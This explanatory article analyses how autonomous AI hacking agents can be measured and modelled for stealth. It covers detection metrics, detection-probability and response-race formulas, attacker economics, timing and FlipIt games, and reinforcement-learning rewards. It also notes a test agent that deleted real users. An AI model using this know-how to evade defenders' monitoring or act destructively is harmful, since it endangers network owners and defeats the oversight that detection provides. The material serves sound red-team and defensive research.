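# Stealth and the risk of detection in autonomous hacking agents

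## What is stealth in a cyberattack, and how can it be counted?

Autonomous hacking agents are AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without a person approving each step. Security teams run them in authorised tests, and attackers have used some in real intrusions. Stealth means reaching an objective with low detection exposure. Detection exposure is the cumulative chance, over the whole operation, that the defender notices the activity and recognises it as an attack.

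Most tests of these agents measure only whether the agent reached its goal. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a final success score doesn't show how the agent got there. This matters most to red teams. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses, whereas a red team imitates a real attacker and also checks whether the defenders notice. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes the purpose of red teaming as strengthening detection and response. If the red team's agent sets off every alarm, the exercise tests the defenders only against noisy attackers.

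### How an agent works through an intrusion

At the centre of an agent sits a language model or a trained policy. A controlling program gives it an objective and a description of its surroundings. The model replies with an action, usually a command; the program runs the command and returns the output; the model chooses its next action in the light of that output. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested a Google model in a loop of this kind and stopped it after 30 rounds of one command each. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, write the full record of such a run, the trajectory, as

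$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_n, o_n)$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the output that came back. The trajectory holds only the agent's side of the story. The defender's reaction appears in it only when it changes an output, for instance when a connection suddenly fails.

Security people divide an intrusion into stages. The Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: studying the target, preparing a tool, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, establishing a foothold, opening a channel for remote control, and carrying out the attacker's goal. ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists 15 tactics. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as stealing passwords, gaining higher permissions or moving from one machine to the next. Agents don't need a fixed route through these stages. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*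 (2026), the attacking agent received an entry point and a set of objectives and had to find its own route between them.

Stealth is one of the 15 ATT&CK tactics, and it is new. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release of ATT&CK split the old tactic "Defense Evasion" into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Stealth* defines the tactic as blending in with legitimate activity or giving off fewer signals, while leaving defensive systems intact. Defense Impairment covers breaking those systems. Counting stealth requires this distinction because an agent that disabled the monitoring would cause very few alerts afterwards, and a simple count of alerts would wrongly rate it as very stealthy.

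### How a log entry becomes a response

Computers and network devices keep logs, running records of what happens on them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computers. Login attempts and software updates are both events. An adverse event has some negative consequence. An incident is a more serious occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate laws or security policies. Most events are harmless, so a defender's work is mostly picking out the harmful ones.

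Defenders do much of their detection with two kinds of software. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from across a network and raises an alert when something matches a rule or departs from a baseline of normal activity. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software watches individual machines and can block activity on them. An analyst reads the alert, looks for related events and decides whether together they meet the organisation's criteria for an incident. If they do, the response begins. Some organisations automate part of the response with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which follows a prepared playbook to quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a password.

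Attacks can go undetected at every step of this process. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of the 12 servers running its directory of users and machines, so the SIEM receives nothing from the other two. Rules that are not sensitive enough miss real attacks, but the guidance considers it more common for rules to be too sensitive and produce so many false alarms that worn-down analysts overlook or postpone the real ones. A badly configured platform that responds automatically can also mistake ordinary work for an attack and cut off a service that people need.

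### Four meanings of "getting caught"

An operation's footprint is everything it leaves that a defender could observe, whether or not anybody looks. An alert is a warning from software. Many attacks leave a footprint without triggering an alert. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* gives results from Picus Security, which runs simulated attacks against its customers' defences. On average, the customers' systems logged 58% of the attacks and raised an alert for 14%, so at least 44 in every 100 attacks were logged without raising an alert. Picus sells products in this area, and simulated attacks aren't real ones, so the exact percentages may not hold on other networks. These caveats are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, though.

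Recognition happens when someone concludes that the activity is an attack. An alert may never lead to recognition, because nobody reads it or because the reader takes it for a false alarm. Recognition can also happen without an alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned firm's 2025 investigations, found that organisations first discovered the evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%.

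Identification means working out who is responsible. Nelson and colleagues place it in the analysis of an incident, where responders should "attempt to determine" which threat actors had a part in it. A defender can remove an intruder without ever learning who it was. A defender can also learn something about an operator before judging the activity hostile, for example when a scanning tool writes its own name into every request. Operational security, or OPSEC, is the set of habits by which operators avoid revealing their presence, identity, tools or findings, so it covers more than avoiding alarms.

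### Counting a ten-step operation

In the invented run below, a red team sends an agent into a cyber range (a simulated network for attack and defence exercises) and asks it to read a marked file on the finance server.

| Step | Minute | Action | Result | On the defender's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Reads the company's public website | Works | Log entry, an ordinary visit |
| 2 | 2 | Guesses a password on the staff portal | Fails | Log entry |
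| 3 | 3 | Guesses a password on an old test server | Fails | Nothing: this server keeps no logs |
| 4 | 6 | Logs in to the portal with a stolen staff password | Works | Log entry, a normal login |
| 5 | 9 | Surveys the internal network | Works | Low-severity alert |
| 6 | 14 | Requests the marked file | Fails | Log entry |
| 7 | 20 | Searches shared folders for another account | Works | Log entries |
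| 8 | 26 | Logs in with an administrator's password | Works | High-severity alert |
| 9 | 28 | Opens the marked file | Works | Log entry |
| 10 | 30 | Saves a copy in a shared folder | Works | Log entry and a leftover file |

An analyst opens the high-severity alert at minute 41 and shuts the agent out at minute 55, almost half an hour after the agent got the file.

The agent's trajectory contains three **failed actions**, at steps 2, 3 and 6. A failure usually means that the agent ran into a control, and controls tend to log the attempts they block, which is why Nelson and colleagues advise monitoring authentication attempts. But the defender's logs hold only two of the three. Other failures never reach the target. The early-2025 model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested often got the syntax of its commands wrong, and a command that breaks on the agent's own machine leaves nothing for the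 defender to see. A larger problem is that the count leaves out successful actions, including steps 4 and 8, which did the real damage and both worked first time. A low failure count may just mean that the agent had working passwords. Mandiant found that intruders who stay hidden for more than a year often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware, and SecurityBrief quotes Picus's co-founder Süleyman Ozarslan as saying that attackers can map a network and gather credentials while many defences stay inactive.

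**Total steps.** Steps are easy to count, and every action is another chance for someone to notice the attack. But the total depends heavily on what counts as a step. The step-based measures in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* variously count commands, subtasks or steps of reasoning, and reasoning leaves no trace on the target's network. Steps also vary widely in size. If one step in a ten-step attack sends 600 connection requests and the other nine send 60 between them, the larger step still counts as one. Dawson and Wood describe two agents that exploited the same flaw in a test application. The agent that took 32 steps proved the flaw by creating a disposable account, while the one that took 16 deleted all five existing users in the process.

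**Requests per minute** measures pressure on the network, which rate limiters respond to. However, an average hides peaks. The invented run makes 660 requests in 30 minutes, an average of 22 a minute, but if step 5 sends its 600 requests within a single minute, the monitoring software will flag that minute. The figure also means little without a baseline, because 600 requests a minute could be routine for a busy web server and very strange for an accountant's laptop. Finally, it misses timing patterns that reveal automation, which Dawson and Wood say their own benchmark doesn't yet cover.

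**Alerts by severity.** This method counts the defender's alerts, here one of low severity and one of high severity. It is closer to what matters, but it partly measures the defender's software. In 2025 MITRE ran emulated attacks against a range of commercial security products, including scenarios inspired by the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-sponsored group Mustang Panda. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that some of the products generated hundreds of alerts, many of them of medium or low severity. An agent's alert count therefore can't be compared across networks without the name of the product, its settings and the number of alerts on a day with no attack. Severity labels are also rough. The low-severity alert at step 5, for example, was the defender's best chance to save the file. Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent because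 the median time between one group's break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

**Time to detection** runs from the attacker's first observable action to the moment the defender notices. In the example, it is 41 minutes if a person has to notice, or nine minutes if an alert on a screen is enough. Investigators of real intrusions use a similar measure called dwell time. Mandiant puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and at 122 days for espionage.

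Such figures leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered, so they probably make defenders look better than they are. A test that ends before anyone notices the attacker also gives only a minimum time to detection. Evidence of when an intrusion began can be lost, too. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the compromise from the criminals, who wanted to be paid, so the time to detection reflects when the criminals chose to reveal themselves. Response time, which runs from detection until the defender has stopped the attacker, should be counted separately. It was 14 minutes in the example. A long response time may be deliberate, since Nelson and colleagues tell responders to weigh quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker for longer.

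**Artefacts left behind.** Files, new accounts and altered settings can outlast the operation, and an investigator may find them months later. In the example, one stray copy of a file remains. A plain count treats it as equal to a new administrator account, which would be far worse. The count also depends on where the intruder went. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that network appliances such as routers have little storage and can't run ordinary security tools, so investigators may find few artefacts on them even after a serious intrusion. Some intruders also clear the logs, which lowers the count but raises suspicion. Mandiant recommends an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly.

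**A judge's score.** A human expert or a language model reads the trajectory and grades the agent's conduct. Dawson and Wood have three language models score six kinds of OPSEC failure from 0 to 1. A judge can notice things that counters miss, such as an agent altering a real user's account when a dummy account would have proved the same point. It can also confuse bad conduct with conduct that is likely to be detected. Deleting someone's account is bad conduct in an authorised test even if no defender ever notices. The main limitation is that the judge sees the agent's transcript but not what the defender sees. In the invented run, the transcript would not show that the server at step 3 kept no logs. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that agreement between their judges shows consistency, not accuracy, and they leave comparisons with human experts and EDR software to later work.

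### A report, a penalty or a limit

How a number affects an agent's behaviour depends on how the designers of a test or training run use it. The simplest option is to report it afterwards. They would record the invented run as a success and note that it took ten steps, failed three times, raised two alerts and went unnoticed for 41 minutes. Readers can weigh these facts as they like, but the agent has no reason to act differently because they don't affect its score.

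A designer can use the number as a penalty, subtracting it from the reward for success. Suppose the file earns 10 points, while each failed action loses 1, a low-severity alert 1 and a high-severity alert 4. The run scores 10 − 3 − 1 − 4 = 2 points, which beats the zero for doing nothing. If a high-severity alert loses 7 points instead, the same run scores −1, and doing nothing becomes the better choice. The penalties determine how much noise a success can justify, and they are the designer's choice rather than a property of the network. They also treat the unlogged failure at step 3 the same as the logged one at step 2.

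Under a hard limit, a run that breaks the rule fails, however valuable its target. With a rule of "no high-severity alerts", the run fails at step 8, two minutes before the agent would have opened the file. With a rule of "at most three failed actions", it passes with exactly three. The first rule fails a run for a single high-severity alert but would pass one that raised fifty low-severity alerts. Dawson and Wood's main score works like a limit applied after the run, since a solved task counts only if most of the judges find the agent's conduct clean. The cap of 30 commands in the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues limited the length of an attempt and had nothing to do with stealth.

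Penalties and limits are harder to apply in practice than reports are. The agent can count its own steps and most of its failures as it goes, but it can't see the alert at step 5. On a cyber range, the organisers can read the defender's console and stop the run or adjust the score, but on a real network nobody gives the attacker that information. A designer who wants an agent to keep within a limit by itself has to use something the agent can see, such as failed actions, as a stand-in for alerts. In the invented run, failed actions are a poor stand-in because neither alert came from one.

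## How does the chance of detection change an operation's risk?

To judge an operation's risk beforehand, a planner or defender needs the probability of detection, because counts of alerts and failed actions only describe an operation that is already over. The simplest model calculates this probability from the number of actions and the chance that the defender recognises any single action as part of an attack.

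### From one action to a whole operation

Suppose the defender notices each action with probability $p$, whatever happened with the others. The first action goes unnoticed with probability $1-p$. For two actions to go unnoticed, both must escape, which has probability $(1-p)(1-p)$, and after $n$ actions the chance of staying unnoticed is $(1-p)^n$. The detection exposure of the operation is the remainder:

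$$P(\text{detected}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a probability $p = 0.002$ of being detected, or one in 500. A human operator who takes 200 actions stays unnoticed with probability $0.998^{200} = 0.67$, so the defender detects about 33% of such operations. An agent that takes 2,000 actions stays unnoticed with probability $0.998^{2000} = 0.018$, so the defender detects about 98%. Detection becomes more likely than not at the 347th action. To match the human's 33%, the agent would need a $p$ ten times lower, or one in 5,000.

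Measured values of $p$ are hard to find. The agents in *Autonomous Adversary* left the kinds of traces that standard monitoring tools record, but the study did not measure how many of them would trigger alerts and left that to later work.

Actions also differ in how likely they are to be detected. If action $i$ is detected with probability $p_i$, the chance of staying unnoticed is the product $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$. An operation with 199 very quiet actions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of detection, and one loud action with a 30% chance has an exposure of about 31%. That is close to the human's 33% above, but almost all of it comes from the loud action.

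### Why alerts aren't independent

The formula assumes that every action has the same, independent chance of detection. But an agent that repeats one kind of action 500 times usually meets the same detection rule each time, and that rule either covers the activity or doesn't. Suppose defenders can't detect the activity on half of all networks, and detect each instance with probability 0.004 on the other half. The average probability is still 0.002, but defenders detect only 50% of 2,000-action operations, rather than the 98% the formula gives, because they miss every action on half the networks. For 200-action operations, the share falls only from 33% to 28%. An average $p$ therefore overstates the danger most for the long, repetitive operations that agents tend to run.

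Many monitoring systems also add alerts together. In risk-based alerting, software scores each alert, totals the scores for a machine or user over a period, and triggers a human review only when the total passes a threshold. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a newly created user and heavy outbound traffic. Each alone may not deserve a review, but all three on one machine within a day might indicate malware and data theft. Under such a rule, the first few actions carry little risk, but a later one carries a lot because it can take the total past the threshold. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in an hour accumulates a far higher total within the period than a person who takes ten, although rules that add up alerts over a week or a month can catch slower intruders as well.

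Uetz and colleagues tested this approach on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four testbeds. They measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. Severity labels alone averaged 72%. A score that combined severity with the number, variety, rarity and regular timing of accumulated alerts averaged 92%. That suggests real attacks tend to produce clusters of related alerts, which the simple formula leaves out.

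Detection also depends on someone reading the alert. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, an organisation with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026), would get about three real ones a week. Crogl's survey found that organisations investigate 37% of alerts, while Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* implies about 72%. Both companies sell security products and relied on surveys, so the gap mainly shows how uncertain this figure is.

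If each action has a 0.002 chance of raising an alert and analysts investigate a random 72% of alerts, they detect 25% of the human's operations and 94% of the agent's. If they investigate 37%, they detect 14% and 77%. But analysts don't choose at random. Ndichu and colleagues describe tired analysts who silence whole categories of alert or skim for the highest severities. An agent whose alerts all fall into a silenced category could take 2,000 actions without attracting attention, while one alert in an unusual category might end the operation. Practitioners in Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, complain of too many alerts with nothing linking them, which is the problem risk-based alerting tries to solve.

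### The race between finishing and being stopped

Detection protects the target only if it leaves time to act. Engineers who guard nuclear material have worked with this idea for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method, simple enough for a programmable calculator, for estimating the chance that guards respond in time to interrupt an intruder. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) explains the core of the method, which is to count back from the end of the intruder's route by the time the guards need. This gives the critical detection point, the latest moment at which detection still gives the guards time to interrupt the intruder.

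In the ten-step run on the finance server, the agent opened the file at minute 28. The analyst needed 14 minutes to shut the agent out, so the critical detection point was minute 14. The high-severity alert came at minute 26, too late to protect the file even if an analyst had opened the alert instantly. Only the low-severity alert at minute 9 left enough time, provided somebody recognised it within five minutes.

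Winn Schwartau put the same idea into a rule for computer security: a defence holds if its protection delays an attacker for longer than it takes to detect the attack and respond. His example is a jeweller's shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm goes off after one second and the police arrive two minutes later, the robbers have 121 seconds.

To combine the race with the detection formula, suppose an operation takes $n$ actions at a steady pace over $T$ hours, and the defender needs $R$ hours after detection to stop it. Only actions in the first $T-R$ hours can lead to a stop, so

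$$P(\text{stopped}) = 1-(1-p)^{\,n(T-R)/T}$$

when $R$ is shorter than $T$, and zero otherwise. Let the human's 200 actions take 20 hours and the agent's 2,000 take two, again with $p = 0.002$.

| | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 10 | 1,000 |
| Operations the defender detects | 33% | 98% |
| Actions that count with a 4-hour response | 160 | 0 |
| Operations the defender stops | 27% | 0% |
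| Actions that count with a 30-minute response | 195 | 1,500 |
| Operations the defender stops | 32% | 95% |

If the defender takes four hours to respond, they have to notice the human within the first 16 hours to stop the operation, and the chance of that is $1-0.998^{160} = 0.27$. The defender can never stop the agent in time, because even if they notice its first action, it finishes two hours before the response. With a 30-minute response, the defender has 19.5 hours to notice the human, so the chance of stopping the human is $1-0.998^{195} = 0.32$. They have an hour and a half to notice the agent, so the chance of stopping it is $1-0.998^{1500} = 0.95$.

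How much noise adds to an operation's risk therefore depends on how fast the defender responds. Cutting the response time from four hours to 30 minutes raises the patient human's chance of failure by five percentage points and the noisy agent's by 95. The two are equally likely to fail at a response time of about an hour and 49 minutes, and the agent is the safer choice for the attacker only when the response takes longer.

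Real defenders' response times may fall on either side of that threshold. In Prophet Security's survey, analysts take an average of 55 minutes to pick up an alert and another 75 to investigate it thoroughly. The total of 130 minutes is ten minutes longer than the agent's entire run. The medians are much shorter, at 23 and 45 minutes. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but a 68-minute response would stop 82% of the agents. The time of day also matters. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of security operations centres run around the clock, so at about a fifth of them an attack at night could go unanswered until morning.

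The table's steady pace is a simplification. If the loudest actions come last, as when an intruder copies out a large amount of data, much of the exposure comes after the critical detection point and the defender does worse than in the table. The deadline also depends on what the defender wants to prevent. Snell and Bingham distinguish stopping intruders before they reach the target, which prevents sabotage, from stopping them before they leave the site, which prevents theft. Likewise, a defender can still prevent a data theft after the agent has opened the file, provided the file hasn't left the network, but has to stop an agent from deleting files before the deletion happens.

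There is little evidence from real incidents. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found only five with an exact time for the data theft. Four of those also had an exact time of discovery, and in all four the thieves took the data before the incident was discovered.

### What exposure costs the attacker

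Whether an attacker should accept these odds depends on what is at stake. The expected value of an operation is

$$E = P(\text{success})\times G - C - P(\text{exposed})\times L$$

where $G$ is the gain from success, $C$ the cost of running the operation and $L$ the loss if the defender exposes it. The loss can include burned access, because the defender revokes stolen passwords and closes the way in. It can include a revealed vulnerability that every other potential victim then fixes. The victim may work out who was responsible, and may retaliate with arrests, sanctions or an attack of its own. Exposure can also spoil the stolen intelligence, since a victim who knows which secrets are gone can change them or plan around the loss.

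An operation can succeed even if the defender detects it. With the four-hour response, the agent succeeds every time and is detected 98% of the time. Simpler models can't represent this because they have no separate term for exposure. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance that the defender detects and blocks it exceeds $1 - c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of the attack and $b$ the benefit. If the benefit is 100 and the cost is 10, the defender has to block more than 90% of attacks, and if AI lowers the cost to 1, that threshold rises to 99%. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a similar equation and predicts that AI will also increase how much each extra unit of spending raises the chance of success.

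Criminals and spies face different risks once the loss from exposure is counted. In the invented figures below, success is worth 1,000, and an operation costs 20 if a human runs it and 1 if an agent does. A criminal loses 10 if exposed, while a spy loses 1,000. Every operation succeeds unless the defender stops it.

| Expected value per operation | Human, 4-hour response | Agent, 4-hour response | Human, 30-minute response | Agent, 30-minute response |
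|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 703 | 989 | 653 | 39 |
| Spy | 376 | 17 | 327 | −933 |

The spy's agent gets the file every time against the slow defender, but it is still a poor choice because the victim nearly always finds out. It is a much worse one against the fast defender. The criminal's agent fails against the fast defender 19 times out of 20 and still makes money on average. Each run costs almost nothing and takes two hours, so the criminal can send copies to hundreds of victims and profit from the few successes. A spy who wants one ministry's documents can't spread the risk this way, because no other ministry holds the same documents and a failed attempt makes the next one harder.

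*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) roughly estimates the income of a criminal group, assuming ten people who make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 6.4% of them. About 13 successes at 165,000 dollars each would bring in about 2.1 million dollars a year before costs, even though more than nine in ten attempts fail.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research drew a related distinction in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. A scalable attack costs about the same however many victims it has, while a targeted attack takes effort for each victim and so needs victims of above-average value. Herley's conclusion for scalable attacks, quoted in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, is that "you attack everyone as often as possible." Agents weaken this distinction because they can tailor an attack with little human effort. *LLMs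 unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that labour costs have kept attackers on widely used software and away from programs with few users. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) costs about 70 US cents per run, which could make small victims worth attacking. If so, more attackers will be able to tolerate detection as criminals do, even when they adapt each attack to its victim.

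Criminals can also have reason to avoid detection. One who reuses the same tool everywhere can lose the use of it everywhere once a single victim publishes what happened. Not all states are cautious, either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a profit-seeker who spreads attacks over soft targets, a pure disruptor, and a state that positions itself for later disruption and hardly cares about cost. That state would still want to stay hidden until it needed the access. The defender usually doesn't know which of these attackers it faces.

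### Axelrod and Iliev: use it now or save it?

If exposure ruins a valuable capability, the attacker also has to decide when the target is worth that risk. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for the owner of a "cyber resource", meaning a way to exploit a particular weakness in a target's systems. It might be an unknown software flaw, an insider or a combination of several things. They describe it with two probabilities:

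- **Stealth** ($S$) is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.
- **Persistence** ($P$) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner doesn't use it.

Stealth in this sense is about reuse. A victim who notices an attack but never fixes the flaw leaves the attacker's Stealth high.

In each period the owner learns the current stakes and uses the resource only if they reach a threshold $T$. Let $q$ be the chance that they do, $G$ the average gain when they do, and $w$ a discount for the future, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9 a year. The value $V$ of the resource is then

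$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV$$

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the resource, takes the gain and keeps whatever survives. The second covers periods of waiting. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{qG}{1-wP+qw(P-S)}$$

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes from 1 to 6, with Persistence $P = 0.8$ and Stealth $S = 0.4$. If the owner waits for a 6, each use gains 6 but uses are rare, and the resource is worth 2.94. If the owner acts on every roll, each use gains 3.5 on average but the resource is soon used up, and it is worth 5.47. The best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, which makes the resource worth 5.77. If Stealth rises to 0.7, it is best to act on every roll. If Persistence rises to 1 and Stealth to 0.5, it is best to wait for a 4 or higher.

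It is therefore better to use a resource early if its Stealth is high, and to wait if its Persistence is high. Waiting is also better when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. The stakes hardly change for criminals who sell stolen card data, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use a resource as soon and for as long as they can. This gives criminals a second reason to tolerate detection, since they have no especially important event to save the resource for.

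The detection formula can give a value for Stealth ($S$). If every detection destroyed the resource, $S$ would be $P$ times the chance of staying unnoticed. With $P = 0.8$, the human who takes 200 actions has a Stealth of 0.54, and the agent who takes 2,000 has a Stealth of 0.015. In the die game, the same resource is worth about 7.0 when the human uses it, with a best threshold of 2, and about 4.0 when the agent uses it, with a best threshold of 3. The higher threshold means that an owner with a noisy agent should be more selective about when to use the resource.

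Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four historical cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown flaws that someone might have fixed at any time, and it went undetected for 17 months. In the model, low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes all favour prompt use, and Stuxnet was used promptly. The model did not favour China's decision to cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, but Axelrod and Iliev treated that case as a mistake by China. Because stakes can be estimated so freely after the event, the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offered a rival model with fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

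The model assumes that the owner knows the present stakes and the distribution of future ones, can estimate $S$ and $P$, and faces a target that doesn't plan its own moves. AI agents make several of these assumptions less realistic. Axelrod and Iliev argued that faster discovery of flaws lowers Persistence, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw, and so gives owners a reason to act sooner. AI has sped up discovery a great deal. But *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) describes a growing backlog of unpatched flaws, because people still check the reports and write reliable fixes. A flaw in the backlog stays exploitable even after others know about it, which raises Persistence and may raise Stealth too. The net effect could go either way and probably differs between pieces of software.

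When resources are easier to discover, they are also easier to replace, so there is less reason to save them. In the model, an owner weighs the stakes before each use, but an agent that chooses its own actions during an operation might use a rare flaw on a minor server because that was the quickest way forward.

### FlipIt: a contest for hidden control

Axelrod and Iliev leave out the defender's choices. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) includes them in a game where an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, and each move has a cost. An attacker's move might be a new break-in, and a defender's might be a password reset or a clean reinstallation. Players can't see each other's moves and find out who was in control only when they move themselves, so a defender can waste a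 move by making it while already in control. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves over time.

In the simplest version both players move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Say the defender moves $\alpha_0$ times a day and the attacker, who is slower, $\alpha_1$ times. The attacker moves in a fraction $\alpha_1/\alpha_0$ of the gaps between the defender's moves and on average lands in the middle of the gap, so holds the resource for half of it. If an attacker's move costs as much as $k_1$ days of control are worth, the attacker's score is

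$$\frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0} - k_1\alpha_1$$

The attacker's net gain is negative whenever half a gap is shorter than $k_1$, so the attacker then does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender who can reset easily should reset often.

One of their examples sets the cost of a move at 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, which can be read as days of holding the resource. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing pace, the defender resets every three days and the attacker breaks in every four and a half. The attacker holds the resource a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as it gains. If automation cut the attacker's cost to 0.15, the attacker would move every two days in equilibrium, the defender would reset only about every 13, and the attacker would hold the resource 92.5% of the time. To drive this attacker out, the defender would have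 to reset more often than every 7.2 hours, compared with every three days before. Resetting that often makes sense only if the defender's own costs fall too, for example by running servers as virtual machines that software can rebuild from a clean copy.

How well the game fits an agent depends on the agent's goal. Van Dijk and colleagues offer it for attackers who want lasting control "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission", but an agent that steals a file in two hours has a one-time mission and completes it before the next reset. The game also treats every move as equally hidden, so 2,000 clumsy actions are no easier to detect than 200 careful ones. This leaves out noise, the biggest factor in the race. Control in the game is all or nothing, as *BG-FlipIn* (2025) points out, whereas an agent may hold only some of the machines on a network. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) lists extensions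 that add multiple resources and limits on how often players can move.

FlipIt may fit agents least well in its treatment of timing. Both players can act at any moment in the game, but *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that real defenders have to fit their work around the business day, while attackers can strike at night. Van Dijk and colleagues also point out that an intruder discovers a password reset by trying to log in, and that an attacker who knows when the defender last moved can defeat a regular schedule by moving right after each reset. An agent can make such checks constantly with little effort, and *QFlip* (2019) has already used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to choose when to move. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend resetting at random intervals drawn from an exponential distribution, so that the time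 since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. Against that defence, even an attacker who learns the exact time of every past reset can do no better than move at regular intervals.

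## How is stealth built into the goals of learning agents?

A learning agent has no preference about how much risk of exposure to take until a designer writes one into its reward, whereas people weigh the same risk differently depending on how much they have to lose. Researchers have mostly designed such rewards for simulated networks, where an agent can fail millions of times without harming anyone.

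### Learning an attack by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually comes to favour actions that led to higher totals. The state describes the situation, such as which machines the agent controls. Transition probabilities determine which state comes next, since an exploit may or may not work. The agent ends up with a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

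$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, built an early simulator for this kind of training, which Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released in 2019 as NASim. Its state records whether the attacker has compromised each machine, whether the attacker can reach it, and whether each exploitable service on it is present, absent or unknown. With 16 machines and five services, the service entries alone allow $3^{80}$ combinations, or about $10^{38}$. The agent can scan a machine or try an exploit against one service on it. Its reward is

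$$R = \text{value of any newly compromised machine} - \text{cost of the action}$$

Schwartz suggests that the cost of an action could stand for time, money, skill, noise or the chance of detection. But in the experiments every action cost 1, and each of two sensitive machines was worth 10. An agent had to compromise at least three machines to get both, so the highest possible score was 20 − 3 = 17. After two minutes of training, the agents' best runs scored between 15 and 17, which means they took three to five actions. A program that acted at random had best scores of −49, −98 and −177 on the three test networks, which means it took 69, 118 and 197 actions.

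A penalty for each action, and to a lesser extent the discount, therefore discourages long runs. But these runs were so short partly because the agents had memorised the network. A score of 17 is possible only without any scans, so the agent must already have known which exploit worked on which machine. It had learned this over thousands of earlier attempts on the same network, which did not count against its final score. A real intruder has to learn this during the attack, and scanning increases the risk of detection.

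Later simulators hide more from the agent. In a partially observable problem, the agent sees only the results of its own actions and has to work out the rest. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that most work with simulators still lets the agent see the full state, which critics have long called an oversimplification because gathering information is central to the job. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extends NASim so that the agent sees only the machines it has discovered. It shuffles the addresses for every run, so memorising them doesn't help, and can generate new networks for testing. The agent also has to decide when to stop, since a real intruder doesn't know how many sensitive machines there are.

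### Two routes to the same target

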